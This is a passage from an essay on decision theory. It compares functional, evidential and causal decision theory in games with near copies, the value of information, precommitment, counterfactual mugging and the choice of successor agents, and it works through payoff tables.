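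Whether the act-choosing FDT agent pays depends on why her copy paid. If the copy didn't consider how she would respond, then supposing a different response doesn't change the copy's payment, and keeping is better by $1. But suppose the copy pays only if it predicts that she will pay on seeing its payment, and it is right 99% of the time. Supposing that her function outputs "pay" is then worth $1.98, and supposing that it outputs "keep" is worth $0.03, so she pays. This case has the same structure as the transparent boxes and is awkward in the same way, because she already has the $3 from her copy when she pays.

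### How alike must near copies be?

Exact copies are rare, and *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that FDT gives you little reason to cooperate with anyone who isn't one. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision rule. They take samples instead of calculating full averages, and use rules of thumb when a problem is too hard. No two agents are likely to do this in quite the same way, so you compute f while your near copy computes another function, g. If you suppose a different output for f, nothing follows about g, so e is zero and you keep your dollar.

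The post allows that two agents might happen to use the same approximation. The value of e would then be the probability that they do, and an FDT agent would pay only if it were above 1/3. The author thinks it is far too low, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the match. The post compares an FDT agent to a CDT agent who regards a perfect physical duplicate as herself. The CDT agent would also cooperate with the duplicate, but would stop if someone painted one of their rooms a slightly different color.

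EDT can recommend paying under weaker conditions. Suppose the ideal rule is equally likely to recommend paying or keeping, and each agent's approximation follows it nine times in ten, independently of the other's. The numbers are then the same as for the two templates, so d is 0.64 and an EDT agent pays. For this reason, the author favors an updateless theory that uses conditional probabilities.

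But the EDT agent has this advantage only while she doesn't know what the ideal rule recommends. If she finds out, d drops to zero, as it did when you saw the template record. The post requires that nothing screens off one choice from the other. That condition is hard to meet in the button case, because the problem is simple enough that a competent agent may well know the rule's recommendation.

A defender of FDT can also question whether using different methods means computing different functions. The two calculators both add, even though their designs differ. Two programs that estimate their expected winnings from random samples will disagree when the options are close, but if one option is worth $2 and the other nothing, both will almost always choose the first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model leaves the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". Soares handles imperfect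 predictors by splitting the problem into cases, and a defender can do the same here. If there is a 95% chance that your near copy carries out your calculation correctly, and otherwise her choice has nothing to do with yours, then e is 0.95 and paying is better by $1.85.

This still leaves the question of what counts as your calculation. Soares distinguishes a person from the algorithm she runs. The part of her that solves a simple game is much smaller than the whole person, with all her memories, moods and habits. If you and an acquaintance must each draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures are identical, you will almost certainly miss the bonus, because what you draw depends on the many ways in which you differ. But in a simple coordination game, you may both use the same short piece of reasoning. On Soares's view, the shared algorithm then governs both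 of you, and neither of you controls the other.

He makes the point with another calculation, in which someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets accordingly. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime, and one step of that test is the same check. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation determined the bet, but both people relied on the same fact about 7 and 1331. An FDT agent facing a near copy can likewise suppose that the step they share has a different output, without supposing that their whole minds are alike.

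The post discusses a related proposal, that two agents might follow the ideal rule exactly in simple problems and approximate it in the rest. The post's objection is that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. This follows if a function is a single table of outputs, because changing any entry would make it a different function. But if you suppose a different output only for one step in one problem, differences elsewhere in the table don't matter. Soares's distinction therefore seems a good answer for near copies who decide by comparing $2 with nothing.

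Functional decision theory is less help for people who are still undecided about decision theory. Soares grants that when someone is wavering over Newcomb's problem, her choice depends on much more about her, including her personality and the arguments she has heard recently. Two near copies in that state may not share a short calculation that determines what they do.

Another possible solution is for each agent to act as if she were setting the output of the ideal rule, since both agents' approximations derive from it. The post replies that an agent who really followed the ideal rule could defect against one who only approximated it, and this would not change what the approximator does. If two agents both imagined themselves in her position, each would expect her own defection to leave the other's choice unchanged, so both would defect.

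One commenter thought the post took the rules for drawing these graphs too seriously. People add logical nodes to a causal model to help predict what will happen when they decide, and agents with different concerns may draw them differently. On this view, you may treat a near copy as sharing your node if that makes a good model. But you then need a standard for good models. If near copies share a node simply because their choices usually match, e is no different from d, and the link through the chewing-gum gene would also qualify.

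Levinstein and Soares say an FDT agent should cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation of" her algorithm, and that the outputs of similar algorithms should vary together. They also say this requires a theory of similarity between functions, which doesn't yet exist. Without one, an FDT agent who can't identify a shared step has to guess at e, much as the two advisers in the fourth check had to estimate d. Past records help her even less, because they show how often similar agents have matched, whereas she needs to know what would have happened if a function had given a different output.

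## Deciding whether to learn more or commit first

An agent who has to guess how closely a near copy's choice is linked to hers might want to learn more before choosing. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. But *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the proof assumes the state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's act, and that the guarantee doesn't hold in games where it does. An EDT agent facing her copy treats her situation as such a game whenever d is above zero.

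An EDT agent may even pay to stay ignorant. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would buy a blindfold in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and knows about the blindfold, she averages $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to see the boxes.

### The postal worker

Oesterheld describes a case in which information harms a whole group in the same way. You are playing the 20-person donation game from the fourth check, where cooperating gives each of the others $2 and defecting gives you $5. You write a C on a postcard and take it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and tells you that the staff have bet on people's replies for years and are now almost never wrong, even about first-time players. They recently started telling every player what the others will do, and their forecasts account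 for the effect of telling. They expect 18 of your 19 fellow players to defect and one to cooperate. The worker then hands you back the card and a pen so that you can change your answer.

If you believe the forecast, you will get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. Write N for the number of other players who cooperate. Then

E[N | you cooperate, forecast] ≈ E[N | you defect, forecast] ≈ 1,

so d is about zero and an EDT agent changes her C to a D. She would do so whatever the forecast was. If the worker had told her that all 19 would cooperate, she would get $43 by defecting and $38 by cooperating.

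But every other player has had the same conversation. Nineteen people defect and get $7 each, and the one cooperator, who heard that everyone else would defect, gets nothing. They average $6.65, but would have had $38 each if the staff had kept quiet and everyone had cooperated. Any one player would have gained by being the only one to hear a forecast, but they lose because they all hear one. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

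The forecast has to be very accurate to have this effect. In the button case, suppose that you and a near copy are each as likely to pay as not, and that your choices match nine times in ten. Someone forecasts the copy's choice and tells you the forecast, and any errors in it are unrelated to your choice.

| Accuracy of the forecast | d after you hear it | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 0.80 | +$1.40 |
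| 90% | 0.49 | +$0.46 |
| 95% | 0.32 | −$0.05 |
| 99% | 0.08 | −$0.75 |

The figures are the same whether she is forecast to pay or to keep her dollar. An EDT agent still pays when the forecast is exactly as reliable as her own choice. With an exact copy, a forecast that might be wrong doesn't lower d at all, just as the friend's hint about the arithmetic didn't lower it in the third check.

### Committing before you hear

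Suppose you know about the postal worker before you reach the post office. You can commit to cooperating whatever you hear, or you can wait and see. If the other players are thinking about the same choice, your committing is evidence that they will commit too. If players who don't commit end up defecting, committing costs you $5 and is worth 38d, so it is worth doing whenever d is above 0.13. This is the usual threshold for cooperating in the donation game, but here d is the value before you hear anything. If everyone commits, a forecast that they will defect can no longer be self-fulfilling.

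A CDT agent also has reason to commit in some cases. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a perfectly trustworthy being will copy you tonight and make you play the donation game against the copies tomorrow, for a thousand times the usual stakes. It leaves you a book on how to bind yourself by self-hypnosis. If you follow CDT and don't bind yourself, you and your copies will all defect and get $5,000 each. If you bind yourself to cooperate before you are copied, you cause the copies to have the same commitment, and you will each get $38,000. But if the copies already exist, nothing you do tonight affects them, so a CDT agent has no reason to commit. An EDT agent commits in either case, provided that she doesn't yet know what the others will do.

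Making a separate commitment for every such problem would be tedious. You could instead become updateless and, in any situation, do what you would have committed to do before you learned that you were in it. An updateless agent still responds to what she learns. As Oesterheld says, if you bite into an apple and it tastes foul, you throw it away, as you would have committed in advance to do. Updatelessness makes a difference only in unusual cases, such as the postal worker's forecast or the bets in the colored rooms, where it saved Beauty from a sure loss. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* observes that someone who maximizes her expected winnings from the start can't accept bets that are bound to lose, since she could do better by declining them all.

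### When keeping the commitment costs you

The trouble comes after you have heard the forecast, when you know that 18 people will defect and you can still take the $5. If you stick to your C, you give up $5 and nobody's choice changes.

Oesterheld's sharpest example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 · 10,000 − 0.5 · 100 = $4,950. Oesterheld grants that once the coin has landed tails, the "winning" move is to keep the $100, though he favors becoming the kind of agent who pays.

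The cost can be much larger. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a computer program that will publish something damaging and cost you $1,000,000 unless you send her $1,000. The publication would hurt her too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of the people who would refuse will pay. People who would refuse then lose $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that people who would pay always lose. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that refusal will cost $1,000,000. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

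Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to act predictably as if you had. Agents who do this tend to get rich without needing hypnosis to bind themselves. This seems right about which agents do best on average, but someone who objects to paying can accept all of it. She objects because she has already seen the coin, and the average includes a world she knows isn't hers. Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce, accept that an agent may rationally want to bind her later self and then, later, rationally want to be free. An EDT agent can take the same view. The argument for committing is therefore strongest for someone who hasn't yet heard the forecast, and it doesn't settle what you should do if you have heard it and never committed.

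In practice, a commitment is also only as good as the beliefs you had when you made it. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, however, Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she responds to each piece of news as her earlier self would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but replies that the earlier self still has to decide which news her later acts should depend on. Letting them depend on more news helps her respond well to surprises but may let others exploit her, while letting them depend on less makes her harder to exploit but may leave her stuck with a bad plan. The author thinks that no rule can settle this without relying on the agent's starting beliefs, and that agents who start with different beliefs may make commitments that clash.

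One commenter suggests that an agent should ignore her observations when choosing a policy but use the results of her own reasoning. This would at least never discourage her from thinking clearly. The author doubts that all other agents would follow the same rule.

Two exact copies start with the same beliefs, so their commitments won't clash. But a copy who commits to paying regardless of what she learns gives up the chance to act on a discovery that the other agent isn't much like her.

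### Evidence about the link itself

Finnveden asks when an EDT agent should look for this kind of evidence. His answer relies on what he calls the "no prediction" assumption, the one made for the button at the outset. Stated exactly, it is that for any observation O that the other agent could make, apart from her own choice and its effects, and for any two acts X and Y open to you,

P(O | you do X) = P(O | you do Y).

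The same must hold for your observations and her acts. Finnveden means to exclude every observation that correlates with an agent's act, even if nobody is trying to predict anything.

Your own choice is one thing you mustn't use when estimating the link. Your copy will pay only if she thinks her choice is evidence about yours, so you may want to work out the link from her side:

P(you pay | she pays) − P(you pay | she keeps).

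If you add that you have decided to pay, both terms become 1, and if you add that you have decided to keep your dollar, both become 0. The difference is zero either way, so you would conclude that your copy has no influence on you and therefore has no reason to pay. The postal worker did the same thing in reverse, by fixing the other players' choices before you had made yours.

Other evidence behaves differently. Suppose a test can come out favorable (T) or unfavorable (F), and your choice has no bearing on the result. Then

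P(copy pays | you pay) = P(T) · P(copy pays | you pay, T) + P(F) · P(copy pays | you pay, F),

and the same equation holds with "you keep" in place of "you pay". Subtracting one from the other gives

d = P(T) · d(T) + P(F) · d(F),

where d(T) and d(F) are the values of the link after each result. The test may raise d or lower it, but on average it leaves d where it was.

The template record doesn't fit this pattern, since it lowered d to zero whichever template it revealed. The equation fails there because your choice is evidence about what the record will show. It fails for the same reason when you learn about your own temperament. So Finnveden's result covers evidence about how alike two agents are, but not about which option they both tend to choose.

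### What a test is worth

In his symmetrical case, which uses the button, you and the other agent can each take a test that shows how closely your choices are linked. If the result is favorable, d is 0.5, and if it is unfavorable, d is 0.1. You both get the same result, and you both know all this in advance. Suppose the two results are equally likely.

With a favorable result, paying is better by 3 · 0.5 − 1 = $0.50. With an unfavorable one, it is worse by $0.70. If you both pay without looking, you should each expect

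0.5 · 0.50 − 0.5 · 0.70 = −$0.10,

so an EDT agent who can't take the test keeps her dollar. If you both test and pay only when the result is favorable, you should each expect 0.5 · 0.50 = $0.25, less the cost of the test. An EDT agent therefore takes any test that costs less than 25 cents.

The same calculation works for other odds:

| Chance of a favorable result | Pay without testing | Test, then pay if favorable (before the cost) | Most the test is worth |
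|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$0.58 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| 0.5 | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 0.8 | +$0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |
| 1 | +$0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

The test is valuable because the best choice depends on its result. If an unfavorable result only lowered d to 0.4, you would pay either way and the test would be worth nothing.

The two agents might also disagree about the odds. Suppose Alice gives a favorable result a 10% chance and Bob gives it 50%. A test that costs 3 cents is worthwhile for both, but one that costs 10 cents is worthwhile only for Bob. Finnveden doubts that taking the more expensive test would be the same decision for Alice as for Bob, so neither could treat their own choice as evidence about the other's.

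The test could be ordinary research into whether the other agent uses an algorithm like yours. Finnveden also considers an agent who already has both programs but doesn't know how to work out a value of d from them, like the two advisers in the fourth check. Thinking more might then count as the test. He warns that this involves uncertainty about logic or even philosophy, which ordinary probability theory doesn't handle well.

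### Whose influence should you check?

The results are stranger when the links run in only one direction. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, each with a d of 0.5. Alice gains nothing by sending money to Bob, because that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol. She should send it to Carol, whose choice is linked to hers, because that is evidence that Bob will also send money to the person whose choice is linked to his, who is Alice.

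Now suppose that each link is really either 1 or 0, with equal probability and independently of the others, and that for 10 cents anyone can find out which. Alice has three plans to compare:

| Alice's plan | She pays | She gets | Net, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Carol without testing | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if her own choice is linked to Bob's | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
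| Send only if Carol's choice is linked to hers | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice does badly to test her own link to Bob, because Bob would then test his own link to Carol and refuse to send money half the time. If Alice instead tests Carol's link to her, Bob would likewise test Alice's link to him. He would find that link in exactly the cases where Alice's choice had any bearing on his, so the test costs her none of the money she could hope to get.

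Finnveden concludes that you should investigate who can influence you rather than whom you can influence. He calls this "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. In the button case, the link between you and your copy is the same in both directions, so you can answer both questions with one test.

### Choosing a successor

An agent who expects to learn things could also hand the decision to a successor or modify herself. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent wouldn't build an updateless EDT agent.

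In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each parent can deploy either a machine that always defects or an updateless EDT agent. Two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same choice. Alice thinks that there is a 50% chance Bob will deploy an updateless agent, and that her own choice of successor is no evidence about his.

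An updateless successor would pay, since it expects −1 + 0.5 · 10 = $4 from paying and about nothing from keeping the dollar. But Alice's choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob's side will do. If Bob's updateless agent would pay, she expects $5 from it whichever successor she deploys. If she deployed an updateless agent too, she would expect only $4, so she deploys the defector. If Bob reasons the same way, they both get nothing, although two updateless agents would have earned them $9 each.

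Finnveden suspects that this holds generally. An EDT agent would want her successor to help agents whose choices were correlated with hers when she built it, and to ignore correlations that only the successor has. She would also want it to keep gathering evidence about her own correlations. In a discussion of *Can you control the past?*, a commenter describes nearly the reverse for CDT, saying that a CDT agent would build a successor that ignores any correlation older than the successor itself.

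Much depends on Alice's belief that her choice is no evidence about Bob's. If her deploying an updateless agent made Bob more likely to do the same by D, deploying one would be better for her by 10D − 1, which is positive when D is above 0.1. Two copies choosing successors would normally be linked far more closely than that. So your successor should still pay your copy, even after hearing something that would break its own link to that copy.

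The claim also depends on the "no prediction" assumption. Finnveden thinks an updateless agent would do much better than a defector if each side could see which successor the other had deployed. Alice must also be able to control how her successor decides. Finnveden offers an example and a conjecture rather than a proof, and he isn't sure what algorithm such a successor would use.

An ordinary EDT agent has less control, because her successor is her later self, following EDT with more information. If that information changes whose choices are linked to hers, her later self may stop helping those she wanted to help. Learning about her bargaining position can do similar harm. For example, when a coin toss decided which copy could pay at a cost of $1 and which at a cost of $4, a rule of paying only in the $1 room was worth $1 on average to each copy. If EDT copies learn who has which room before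 they can commit to that rule, they lose the deal.

### What to learn, and when

For an EDT agent who updates on what she learns and hasn't yet committed herself, this suggests the following rule:

| Information | What to do | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| How alike you and the other agent are | Seek it if it could change your choice and costs less than it is worth | The result is unrelated to what either of you will choose, she can run the same test, and the result applies to your later self too |
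| What she will choose, which way you both lean, or which of you will be better placed to help the other | Commit first, or put off learning it until you have chosen | Your commitment is evidence about hers, and you will be able to keep it |
| Details that neither of you has any reason to act on, such as the typeface | Learn them whenever you like | They are unrelated to both choices and change neither the link nor the payoffs |
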